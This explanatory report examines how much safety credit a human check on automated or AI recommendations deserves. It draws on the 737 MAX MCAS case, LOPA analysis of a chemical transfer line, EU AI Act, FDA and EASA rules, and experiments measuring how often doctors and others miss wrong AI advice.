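Aircraft certification also sets equipment requirements using an assumed human response. On the Boeing 737 MAX, this practice contributed to a design that could not tolerate the way real crews responded.

The aircraft had a software function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It acted when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. In the original design, one faulty sensor could activate it. According to NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigators, Boeing classified an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". Boeing based this classification on the assumption that pilots would readily recognise the movement, counteract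 it immediately with the normal controls and, if it continued, follow a memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance allowed these assumptions.

Boeing checked the classification with pilots in a simulator, but simulated only the stabiliser's movement and not the sensor fault that might cause it. The pilots therefore saw one clear problem. On the real aircraft, the same faulty sensor reading also set off a device that shakes the control column to warn of a stall, and produced messages that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

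Three crews met this combination, and NTSB found that each responded differently and that none matched Boeing's assumptions:

- On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, the captain used the cutout switches to stop the automatic movement, turned the system back on, saw the problem return and switched it off again. The crew worked through three checklists and landed safely.
- The next crew to fly the same aircraft countered more than 20 automatic nose-down movements over six minutes before losing control. All 189 people on board died.
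- In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew apparently used the cutout switches, but the aircraft remained out of balance and hard to hold level. Flight data suggest that the switches were no longer in the cutout position shortly before the crash, which killed 157 people.

Between the first accident and the Ethiopian crash, the FAA published a correct response by revising the flight manual to describe the effects of a faulty sensor and instruct crews to leave the switches in the cutout position. A human action needs a written procedure before it can be credited, but these crews also had to recognise which procedure applied while several other warnings competed for their attention.

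The NTSB recommended that the FAA require Boeing to reconsider its assessments of the MAX, taking into account every alert that could accompany a failure, and that other manufacturers do the same for their aircraft. It also asked the FAA to develop methods for validating assumptions about pilots and then write those methods into its rules. A 2002 joint study by the FAA and industry had found that no method existed for evaluating the probability of human error in operating a particular design. The remaining recommendations included cockpit tools that would direct pilots to the most urgent action.

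The FAA allowed the MAX to return to service in November 2020, after ordering changes that made the aircraft depend less on its pilots. MCAS now compares two sensors and does not act if they disagree. It activates only once per event, and it cannot move the stabiliser further than a pilot can counteract by pulling on the control column. The FAA also required simulator training. In December 2020, Congress passed a law requiring new airliner designs, starting two years later, to have alerting systems that help crews prioritise their actions. In 2022, Congress exempted the last two versions of the MAX, on condition that Boeing added other safety improvements.

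### Why a factor of 10 does not carry over to confirming recommendations

At the transfer line, the operator's action is as simple as the crane driver's, because pressing "override" keeps the valve shut. The operator can also take longer to think than a nuclear crew can, because nothing moves until someone confirms. Spending ten minutes on each of the 1,000 recommendations would take about 167 hours a year, or 33 for each of the five crews, which a plant could probably spare. Lack of time is therefore a poor reason to refuse credit here, but the other conditions are much harder to meet.

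The crane driver's credit depends on hearing an alarm when something is wrong. An operator checking a model's recommendations gets no such warning, because a dangerous recommendation reads "safe", just like the harmless ones. The time calculation is also incomplete, because it has to include the time taken to notice the problem, and without a warning the operator may never notice it. The drills with cards would not help, since a card announcing that the recommendation was wrong would give away the answer.

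The two tasks also require opposite behaviour. The safety analysis assumes that an operator will trust an alarm and follow the instructions without question, but an operator who trusts a wrong recommendation in the same way lets the accident happen. A plant could train its staff to respond to alarms quickly and reliably, correctly measure a PFD of 0.1 for that response, and still not know how often they would contradict a model.

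**The correct response.** HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* says that every alarm should have a defined response. The transfer-line operator has a defined way to refuse, but also has to decide when to use it. Engineers can write an instruction for a danger they foresaw, such as checking for an open drain valve before every transfer, but not for a model error that nobody expected. To catch such an error, the operator would have to diagnose a novel fault, which LOPA does not credit even when an alarm has sounded.

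LOPA requires the operator's information to be separate from whatever started the event. If a stuck level gauge leads the model to recommend a transfer and also feeds the operator's screen, the operator sees a normal reading that seems to confirm the advice. On the 737 MAX, one sensor both activated MCAS and set off misleading cockpit warnings, though the pilots at least knew that something was wrong. A separate gauge would help the operator, but the model's advice might still influence how they read it, and that dependence needs to be measured separately.

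**Practice.** Each crew confirms about 200 recommendations a year. If the company counted these as practice, the formula from Bridges and colleagues would give a PFD of 0.0009 under ideal conditions. But nearly all of that practice is in approving. Each crew gets a chance to refuse a wrong "safe" only about once in five years. Counting only those chances as practice (n = 0.2 a year), the formula gives 0.058, about sixty times higher. Slight fatigue would double this to 0.12, which is too high for any credit. These figures don't predict the PFD for the transfer line, because the formula is for responses to alarms, but they show how much the result depends on what the company counts as practice.

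The plant could still claim the factor of 10 for some dangers by turning the check into an ordinary alarm response. It could install a pressure sensor, independent of the model and the shut-off, that sounds an alarm when the line is unsafe. Operators would have a written instruction to refuse the transfer whenever they hear the alarm. LOPA's usual conditions would then apply, and the plant could test the response with drills. For the open drain valve, the plant could claim more credit for a captive key than for the operator.

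The company has no established figure for the remaining errors. LOPA gives no credit to a safeguard without a validated PFD, so the analyst has to multiply by 1 instead of the 0.1 the company had hoped to use. The plant's expected accident frequency stays at 0.1 a year, ten times its target, until the company reduces the risk in some other way or measures how often its operators catch a wrong recommendation.

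## When does a human check change what the law requires?

At the transfer line, an analyst with no measured figure for the operators multiplies by 1, which gives them no credit. Legislators give a kind of credit, without using risk-reduction factors, when they exempt a system or put it in a lighter class because a person reviews its output. They can also impose duties on the review. The European Union's AI Act mostly imposes duties, American law on medical software grants an exemption, and European aviation has a graded scheme that does some of both.

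### Exemptions under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's heaviest requirements apply only to "high-risk" systems. Article 6(1) covers AI that is a regulated product (such as a medical device) or a safety component of one, if the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, asylum decisions and safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity.

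Adding a human check does not take an Annex III system out of the high-risk class. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement has "no effect on the classification", because it cannot change the system's purpose. The provider (the company that develops the system and puts it on the market) can claim an exemption under Article 6(3) only if the system does at least one of four limited kinds of work.

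| Condition in Article 6(3) | AI that can qualify | AI that does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Performs a narrow procedural task | Sorts visa documents into fixed folders | Labels documents "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improves the result of finished human work | Flags contradictions in a completed report | Offers a substantially different solution |
| Detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence a finished human assessment without proper human review | Compares officials' completed eligibility checks with earlier ones | Proposes outcomes on live cases |
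| Prepares for an assessment | Indexes, searches and links files | Gives an assessment that leads to an outcome |

Such systems are exempt because they do not materially influence the decision. The exemption therefore depends on how little the AI does, and hardly at all on how strong the human check is. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), a legal commentary, the draft offers no general exemption for systems that pose no significant risk. A system that profiles people is always high-risk. The Commission also assesses linked modules as one system, so a provider cannot qualify for the exemption by splitting a recommendation into several harmless-looking steps.

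Only the condition on past decisions depends on how well a person reviews the AI's output. The Commission wants that review to be "meaningful and comprehensive". The reviewer must weigh the AI's result alongside the material behind the original assessment, and the system must flag a discrepancy and give information about it. But nobody has to show that reviewers recognise mistaken flags. The provider assesses its own system. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, the provider must still document that assessment and register the system. National authorities can ask to see the assessment.

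Suppose the supplier of the transfer-line model sold a version to a gas network as a safety component. Software that only gathered the drain-valve position, the pressure and the maintenance records on one page could reasonably be called preparatory. If it also displayed "safe to open", it would be making the assessment itself, and it would stay high-risk even if the operator carefully confirmed each message.

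### Advice as a safety component

Article 6(3) does not apply to regulated products. For those, the argument that a system only advises has to rest on the definition of a safety component. Under the amended Act, a component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety, or if its failure endangers people or property. The amendment excludes systems used solely for "non-safety related aspects of user assistance", unless their failure would endanger health and safety. A provider therefore could not use this exclusion by calling the transfer-line advice "user assistance" if an incorrect "safe" result could cause an accident.

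The provider might reply that a wrong "safe" output endangers nobody as long as an operator has to confirm it. Under the European Commission's draft on products, which predates the amendment, the answer depends partly on how much the AI influences the hazard. The draft counts false negatives as failures, and enabling a hazardous operation as endangerment. Both points favour treating the model as a safety component. However, the draft doesn't say whether assessors should assume that the operator follows wrong advice. If they assume an alert operator, the human check lowers the class without any evidence that it works. The test drawn earlier from TR 5469 avoids this by assuming that the operator follows every recommendation.

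The transfer-line model could also fall outside the high-risk class because Annex III does not list chemical plants, and a model that the company built for its own control room may not be a component of any regulated product. The AI Act's rules on human oversight would then not apply, even though an accident would be just as bad. The company would still have its duties under other safety law.

### What Article 14 asks of the check

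Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, notice anomalies, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system provides information or recommendations for human decisions, as an advisory system does.

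Article 26 also requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This covers much of what a safety engineer would list as preconditions.

Article 14 sets no minimum share of wrong recommendations that operators must catch. Providers have to assess the necessary oversight measures in their technical documentation, and Article 9 requires them to test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they define in advance. A provider could include the probability that operators miss a wrong recommendation among those metrics, but the Act does not require it. A company could therefore comply by writing a good manual, explaining automation bias in a training course and fitting a stop button, without knowing what share of wrong recommendations its operators catch.

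The Act sets a more specific rule for deployers that use AI to identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must normally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. The second person adds little if the same lookalikes fool both, and the Act does not require evidence of whether that happens.

The July 2026 amendment left the wording of Article 14 unchanged but postponed the duties on high-risk systems, which had been due to apply from August 2026, to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The European Union attributed the delay to late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities.

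Three other changes affect the human check:

- If a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can go on selling identical units without meeting the new duties. A plant could install an unchanged advisory system in 2029 that never had to satisfy Article 14.
- AI in machinery now comes under the Machinery Regulation. The Commission has to write corresponding requirements into that law, to apply by 2 August 2028.
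- The general duty to train staff in AI is weaker. Companies must support their staff's "AI literacy", but do not have to guarantee any particular level in any individual. The stricter requirement of competence in Article 26 still covers the people who oversee high-risk systems.

### Medical software that a clinician can review

American law gives the human check far more credit. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software. In 2016, as the FDA recounts, Congress removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance that the agency reissued on 29 January 2026, explains the four criteria that such software has to meet:

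1. It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern such as a continuous series of glucose readings.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. Its maker intends the professional to be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, and not to rely primarily on the recommendation.

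The fourth criterion is the clearest example of a human check reducing what the law requires. Software that meets all four criteria is not a device, so the FDA does not review it as one before sale.

Software for time-critical decisions fails the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis of its advice. For example, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against certain software that predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble, but software that predicts an event within the next 24 hours remains under its oversight. The agency also says that urgency makes automation bias worse. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the limit on time-critical use used to be part of the third criterion, and the FDA still has not explained when a decision counts as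 time-critical. Moving the limit at least makes the reasoning clearer, since it now depends on whether the clinician has time to check the advice.

The FDA recommends that developers identify the inputs, describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm, report the results of clinical validation, and show what is known and unknown about the individual patient, including missing or corrupted data. This information is useful to a reviewer, but the FDA suggests usability testing only "in some cases" and does not ask developers to report how often clinicians catch wrong advice.

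Suppose that two products each give 100,000 recommendations a year and that 1 per cent are wrong. Clinicians miss a tenth of the wrong recommendations from one product and half of those from the other:

100,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 100 wrong recommendations that take effect

100,000 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 500 wrong recommendations that take effect

If both developers provide the same explanations, both products can meet the fourth criterion.

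Errors of omission are a further difficulty. The FDA includes them in its description of automation bias, but its remedy is to let clinicians review the basis of a recommendation, and they have nothing to review when the software makes no recommendation. The guidance lists warnings about drug interactions and allergies among the functions that can qualify for the exemption, although participants in the prescribing experiment described earlier made errors of omission with software of this general kind.

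The other criteria do confine the exemption to cases where checking is relatively easy. The professional has time, and the inputs are facts clinicians can understand and discuss. A medical counterpart of the transfer-line model, which reads a continuous stream of sensor data, would probably fail the first criterion and remain a device even if its explanations were excellent.

### EASA's levels

EASA grades AI applications by how much authority passes from the person to the machine. At Level 1 (assistance), the person makes every decision. Level 1A enhances what the person perceives, and Level 1B helps them choose between options. At Level 2 (human-AI teaming), the system can also make some decisions and carry out actions while the person oversees it. At Level 3 (advanced automation), the human user may be remote or "not present during the operation", according to EASA's announcement of its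 latest concept paper.

The transfer-line model would be Level 1B. EASA attaches more objectives to higher levels, so keeping the decision with a person reduces what a developer has to do. The level, like usage levels A1 and A2 in TR 5469, depends on who has authority over the action, not on how well that person uses it.

Under the human-factors objectives in EASA's 2024 concept paper, systems from Level 1B upward should give the user a clear and relevant explanation at the right moment and indicate how reliable the output is. For teaming, EASA adds objectives on how the person and the system maintain a shared picture of the situation and communicate. Designers should also make user errors less likely, give users a chance to detect those that occur, and help them manage a failure of the AI.

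These objectives are not yet binding law. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for Levels 1 and 2, covering AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site, reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would add the framework to the rules for each part of aviation. The AI Act affects aviation mainly through such rules, because the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when writing them.

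Aviation comes closer than the AI Act or the FDA to requiring a demonstration that the human check works. The existing European specification for large aeroplanes, CS 25.1302, requires manufacturers to show that trained crews can safely perform their tasks with the installed equipment, which they often do by testing pilots in simulators. The quality of this evidence depends on the scenarios chosen, and Boeing's simulations for the 737 MAX omitted the sensor fault. The equivalent mistake for an advisory model would be to test pilots only with good advice. Even a well-chosen test shows only that some crews coped with some scenarios, not how likely a crew is to miss an error.

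### Green's argument that oversight legitimises flawed systems

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some restrict fully automated decisions, some stress that officials may depart from the algorithm's advice, and some require "meaningful" human involvement.

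Green argues from experimental evidence that people are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong and at correcting it. If that is right, an oversight rule fails to protect the public while giving agencies a reason to adopt algorithms that would otherwise look unacceptable, since officials can answer every complaint about errors by pointing to the person who has the final say. The rule also makes it easier for the vendor and the agency to avoid responsibility. Green concludes that such rules can be worse than useless because they create a false sense of security.

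The argument fits the American medical exemption best, where the promise of human review removes a layer of regulation. It fits Article 6 less well, since the Commission refuses to lower a system's class merely because a person is involved. Article 14 is in between. It applies alongside requirements on data, accuracy and risk management, so a provider cannot lawfully substitute oversight for them. But the provider can count oversight among the measures that reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level, even if it has not measured oversight's effect.

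The claim about legitimacy is harder to establish than the claim about performance. Green's survey describes the policies but does not compare agencies that had an oversight rule with similar agencies that did not. Without the rule, some agencies would probably have bought the same algorithm and used it with no person involved.

Courts can also find that a decision was automated even though a human formally had the final say. EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score, even though the lender is formally free to disagree with it. This test depends on how people actually use the output, and it could be adapted to safety.

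Green would still allow human oversight, but he wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, support any proposed form of oversight with empirical evidence, and submit both to public review before adoption. The demand for evidence resembles LOPA's requirement for a validated PFD, but it is easier to meet at a chemical plant than in many government offices, because engineers can establish whether a drain valve was open, while people may never agree on whether an official should have granted someone parole.

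### Elish's moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that an operator in an automated system can absorb the moral and legal blame for an accident, which protects the technology and the companies behind it. A car's crumple zone similarly absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator is the nearest human to the accident, but may have had little control over what caused it.

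One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators took the light to mean that the valve was closed. Another is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The crew suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions that automation had given them little chance to practice. In both cases, Elish argues, public accounts gave too much weight to the operators' mistakes and too little to the system that had led to them.

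Two historical cases cannot show how often this happens, and Elish presents them as cautionary tales. A later accident tests her argument. In 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable, but they charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

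The criminal case was only against the driver, so the outcome looks like a moral crumple zone, although she had control at the wheel. The NTSB found that she had been looking at her phone and that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also criticised Uber's risk assessment, its supervision of drivers, and its lack of adequate measures against the complacency that automation can produce. Uber therefore controlled the conditions that made inattention likely.

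For the transfer line, Elish's argument means that the operator's legal power to refuse is a poor measure of their control. If a stuck gauge misled the operator, there would still be a record of their personal approval.

### The case for a named person

Defenders of human oversight can accept much of this and still insist that a named person be responsible for each decision. A court cannot question a model under oath or punish it, and if nobody is responsible for a decision, an organisation can blame "the system" indefinitely. People harmed by a decision need somebody who can explain it and has the power to reverse it. Accountability may also improve the check itself. In an experiment that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 2000, participants showed less automation bias when the researchers made them accountable for their overall performance or their accuracy.

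This is a good reason to name someone, but it does not justify crediting that person with a risk-reduction factor. An operator who takes full responsibility for a transfer can still miss the open drain valve. The argument is also not enough to show that the named person should be the operator. A fair rule would match responsibility to control, and the operator controls only part of the safeguard. Someone else bought the model, decided how many gauges to install and set the shift pattern.

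Matching the two also requires better records than a list of confirmations. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes a "decision–action lineage", an auditable chain linking the source data, the recommendation, the decision, the action and its effect. At the plant, such a record could show which gauge readings were on the screen, how old they were and how long the operator had to consider them. An investigator could then tell whether the operator ignored a warning or never received it.

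The plant could reasonably hold its operators responsible for following the written checks, such as reading the drain-valve indicator before every transfer. A named manager should be responsible for the claim that operators catch nine in ten wrong recommendations, because only management can pay for the tests that would support it, or shut down the line if operators fail them.

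## How often do people catch a wrong recommendation?

A manager who claims that operators catch nine in ten wrong recommendations can compare that figure with experimental results. Since the 1990s, researchers have deliberately given people wrong automated advice and counted how often they followed it. Most of the recent experiments involve doctors, whose work is quite different from watching a level gauge, but the experiments are still the best available guide to the miss probability, the chance that a person fails to notice a wrong output.

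### Why people follow wrong advice

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports one of the earliest of these experiments. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes how 80 students flew a basic flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended what to do. The aid was very reliable but not perfect. The students without it did better, although both groups had the same instruments.

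*Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious-disease medicine, quotes Skitka and colleagues' explanation of why the extra information can make people do worse: automated cues make them less likely to look for other information or think hard about the information they have. In a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey traced the problem to how people divide their attention. They concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that training and instructions do not prevent it.

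In the transfer line example, three operators could all confirm the wrong "safe" recommendation despite the open drain valve. One reads "safe" and never looks at the valve's indicator. Another sees that the indicator shows "open" but decides it must be faulty because the model would have detected an open valve. A third looks at the indicator without taking in what it shows.

Digital Health Insights (2026) describes two experiments in which doctors trusted an AI's classification of patients over their own evidence. In one of them, they did so even though the treatment had no effect.

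### Sensitivity and threshold

An operator who accepts nine out of ten wrong recommendations may be unable to tell them from right ones, or may have doubts and accept them anyway. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations, and *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI.

The theory treats the operator's suspicion that something is wrong as a single quantity. Suspicion is higher on average when the recommendation is wrong, but it varies from case to case, so some right recommendations look more suspicious than some wrong ones. The operator overrides whenever suspicion exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity is the distance between the average suspicion for wrong recommendations and the average for right ones. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the formulas for someone checking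 AI-assisted work:

Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Threshold: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of wrong recommendations that the person overrides, and F is the share of correct ones they override. The miss probability is 1 − H. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1, z(0.16) is about −1 and z(0.023) is about −2.

An operator who overrides 84 per cent of wrong recommendations and 16 per cent of right ones has a sensitivity of 2 and a neutral threshold of 0. A colleague who overrides 50 per cent of wrong ones and 2.3 per cent of right ones also has a sensitivity of 2, but a threshold of 1. The colleague is equally good at telling right recommendations from wrong ones but accepts recommendations more readily. Someone who overrides half of each has a sensitivity of 0 and tells them apart no better than chance.

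The difference between low sensitivity and a high threshold for refusing matters when a plant tries to catch more errors. An operator who never looks at the drain-valve indicator has almost no sensitivity to that fault, so telling them to be more sceptical would only make them refuse more transfers at random. A lower threshold would help an operator who sees the open valve but explains it away, because they already have the evidence.

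Lowering the threshold has a cost, however, because the operator also rejects more good advice. The formulas give the following shares of right recommendations that a person has to override to achieve a given miss probability:

| Wrong recommendations missed | Right ones overridden if d′ = 1 | Right ones overridden if d′ = 2 | Right ones overridden if d′ = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 16% | 2% | 0.1% |
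| 10% | 61% | 24% | 4% |
| 1% | 91% | 63% | 25% |

In a year, the transfer-line model correctly reads "safe" about 980 times and wrongly reads "safe" once. Operators with a sensitivity of 2 would have to refuse about 230 safe transfers a year to catch 90 per cent of the wrong readings.

The best threshold depends on how common errors are and what is at stake. According to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, a person should override when the evidence favours "wrong" over "right" by at least this ratio:

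(right recommendations ÷ wrong recommendations) × (stakes when right ÷ stakes when wrong)

At the transfer line, the first part of the ratio is 980. If an accident matters 1,000 times as much as a needless delay, the ratio is about 1, which gives the neutral threshold. With a sensitivity of 2, the operators would then miss 16 per cent of wrong readings. If an accident matters 10,000 times as much, they should miss only 1.5 per cent and refuse 56 per cent of good transfers. But if they behave as though an accident were only ten times as bad as a delay, perhaps because managers complain about every delay, they would miss about 90 per cent by the same formula. Operators who readily accept recommendations can therefore be responding sensibly to a reliable model and the wrong incentives, even if the rarity of errors has not made them less attentive.

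An overall accuracy score can hide how often people catch wrong recommendations, as *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns. If 10 of 100 recommendations are wrong, one operator might catch nine of them but needlessly override nine good ones, while another catches one and needlessly overrides one. Both make ten mistakes and score 90 per cent, but the first misses one wrong recommendation and the second misses nine.

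### A trial with physicians trained in AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial, run in Pakistan in 2025, that tested whether wrong recommendations mislead physicians who have been trained to use AI. The 44 physicians had each completed 20 hours of training, which included how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual resources. Half of them received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

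Reviewers scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians given error-free advice averaged 84.9 per cent, and those given partly wrong advice averaged 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

This is good evidence that wrong advice does damage. The 73.3 per cent figure is an average across three flawed cases and three clean ones, and it includes marks for things like the quality of the suggested tests, so it is not the share of errors that physicians caught.

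The physicians' first-choice diagnoses allow a rough estimate. They were right in 90.5 per cent of cases when all the advice was correct and 76.1 per cent when some of it was wrong, a difference of 14.4 points. If the wrong advice lowered accuracy only in the three cases where it appeared, half the total, the drop in those cases was twice as large, about 29 points. If those three cases were also no harder than the rest, physicians gave a wrong diagnosis in about 38 per cent of them.

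Even that figure includes physicians who never saw the errors, because consulting the model was optional. NEJM Clinician, a digest of research for doctors, reports that about 70 per cent of participants consulted it. If those who didn't did as well as the group with error-free advice, those who read the flawed advice went wrong about half the time. This estimate depends on several assumptions and on only 22 physicians in each group, so it should not go into a safety calculation.

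A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, also planted errors in three of six cases, but it was designed to test whether behavioral nudges reduce automation bias. It used a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, and 72 physicians.

### Radiologists and wrong diagnoses

Radiology studies come closer to measuring the probability that a person misses a wrong recommendation. Early research examined software that marks suspicious areas on a scan. Alberdi et al. (2009) used computer-aided cancer detection to analyse how such tools lead people into errors of omission. Later studies gave people reading scans a complete judgement to accept or reject.

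*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes the best-known experiment, a 2023 mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. With each mammogram, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen it. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

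When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, more experienced readers did better, but even the very experienced rated only 45.5 per cent correctly, compared with 24.8 per cent for moderately experienced readers and 19.8 per cent for inexperienced ones. These comparisons do not show how the radiologists would have rated the same images without a suggestion, so the advice may not have caused all of the errors.

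In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested real model output by asking 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others received a diagnosis from GPT-4 with little or no explanation, with a step-by-step explanation, or at the top of a ranked list of five possibilities. The researchers left the model's errors in place and counted how often a radiologist's diagnosis matched the model's.

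| Form of the advice | Matched a right diagnosis | Matched a wrong diagnosis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Little or no explanation | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Step-by-step explanation | 91–94% | 30% |
| Ranked list of five | 75–88% | 63–80% |

The ranges separate cases where the model's explanation was correct from cases where it was not. With the ranked list, radiologists followed wrong advice nearly as often as right advice. Their signal detection sensitivity was at most about 0.8, compared with roughly 2 for the step-by-step group. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop considering diagnoses that are not on it.

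The step-by-step group was also the most accurate, 12.2 percentage points above the group without AI. The researchers attribute this to doctors being better able to spot the model's errors, but the results for wrong diagnoses give little support for this, since radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with a step-by-step explanation as with almost none. They followed right advice slightly more often, and the model was right more often when it had to explain its steps (80 per cent of cases, compared with 75).

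The percentages for wrong diagnoses come from very few cases. The version of the model that was right on 75 per cent of the 20 cases made only five errors, and the other two made seven and four. One unusually misleading case could change the percentages considerably. A match also does not prove that the advice persuaded the radiologist, who may have reached the same wrong diagnosis alone.

In 2021, *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians* compared doctors who had an AI-generated list of possible diagnoses with doctors who did not. On the cases where the list omitted the right answer, doctors with the list were right 30.7 per cent of the time and doctors without it were right 38.6 per cent of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. Most of the errors made with the list would probably have happened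 without it, because the cases were hard.

*Black Box Warning* cites a study of patient care in which software had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, from electrocardiograms. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10 per cent led to unnecessary drugs. The medical figures for accepting a wrong recommendation therefore range from around 25 to 30 per cent at best to around 80 per cent at worst.

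### Advice outside medicine

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people in ten datasets. Four of the datasets were medical. In the others, people looked for faked videos, false headlines or fraudulent hotel reviews, judged whether book or beer reviews were positive, or predicted whether an offender would be rearrested.

People's own answers differed from the AI's in about a third of cases. When the person was right and the AI was wrong, people kept their own answer 80 per cent of the time, but they also kept it 66 per cent of the time when the AI was right and they were wrong. They rejected most advice that contradicted their own answer, whether or not it was correct, so the 80 per cent figure overstates how well they could spot the AI's mistakes.

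Those two averages imply a sensitivity of about 0.4. People who discriminate that poorly would have to reject about 80 per cent of right advice to miss only 10 per cent of wrong advice. The problem here is the opposite of the ready acceptance in the mammography study, which is a reason to be careful with the general claim that people trust machines too much. People may defend an opinion they have already formed, but otherwise adopt whatever the screen shows.

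The 80 per cent figure covers only people who had the right answer before they saw the wrong advice. Someone who had independently made the same mistake as the AI would see the advice as confirmation, so the overall probability of missing a wrong recommendation must be higher than 20 per cent.

### When a person and a model do better together

The strongest evidence for human checks comes from tasks that people do well. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which people classified images of birds. The AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time and people alone 81 per cent, but people with the AI's advice reached 90 per cent.

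This result means that people missed at most 37 per cent of the AI's errors. The AI was wrong in 27 per cent of cases and the person and AI together in 10 per cent, so the miss probability would be 10 ÷ 27 if every remaining error was one the person had failed to correct. It may have been far lower, since people could have introduced some of those errors themselves.

The same experimenters used the same design to test the detection of fake hotel reviews. The AI alone was again right 73 per cent of the time and people alone 55 per cent. People working with the AI were right 69 per cent of the time, so they must have overturned a right answer from the AI in at least 4 per cent of cases.

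The two tasks fit the pattern that Vaccaro and colleagues found in their meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in standard deviations, so that 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium:

| Comparison | Average difference |
| --- | --- |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, compared with whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
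| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

AI advice usually helped people, but people and AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone, except on tasks where people were better than the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Explanations and statements of the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average.

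The results varied enormously between experiments, and some critics fault the experiments' design. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that experiments that do not help people learn also stop them from adapting how they work with the AI. If so, an operator who finds out whether each override was right might do better than the average participant. A plant can often provide that feedback, for example by sending someone to look at a valve.

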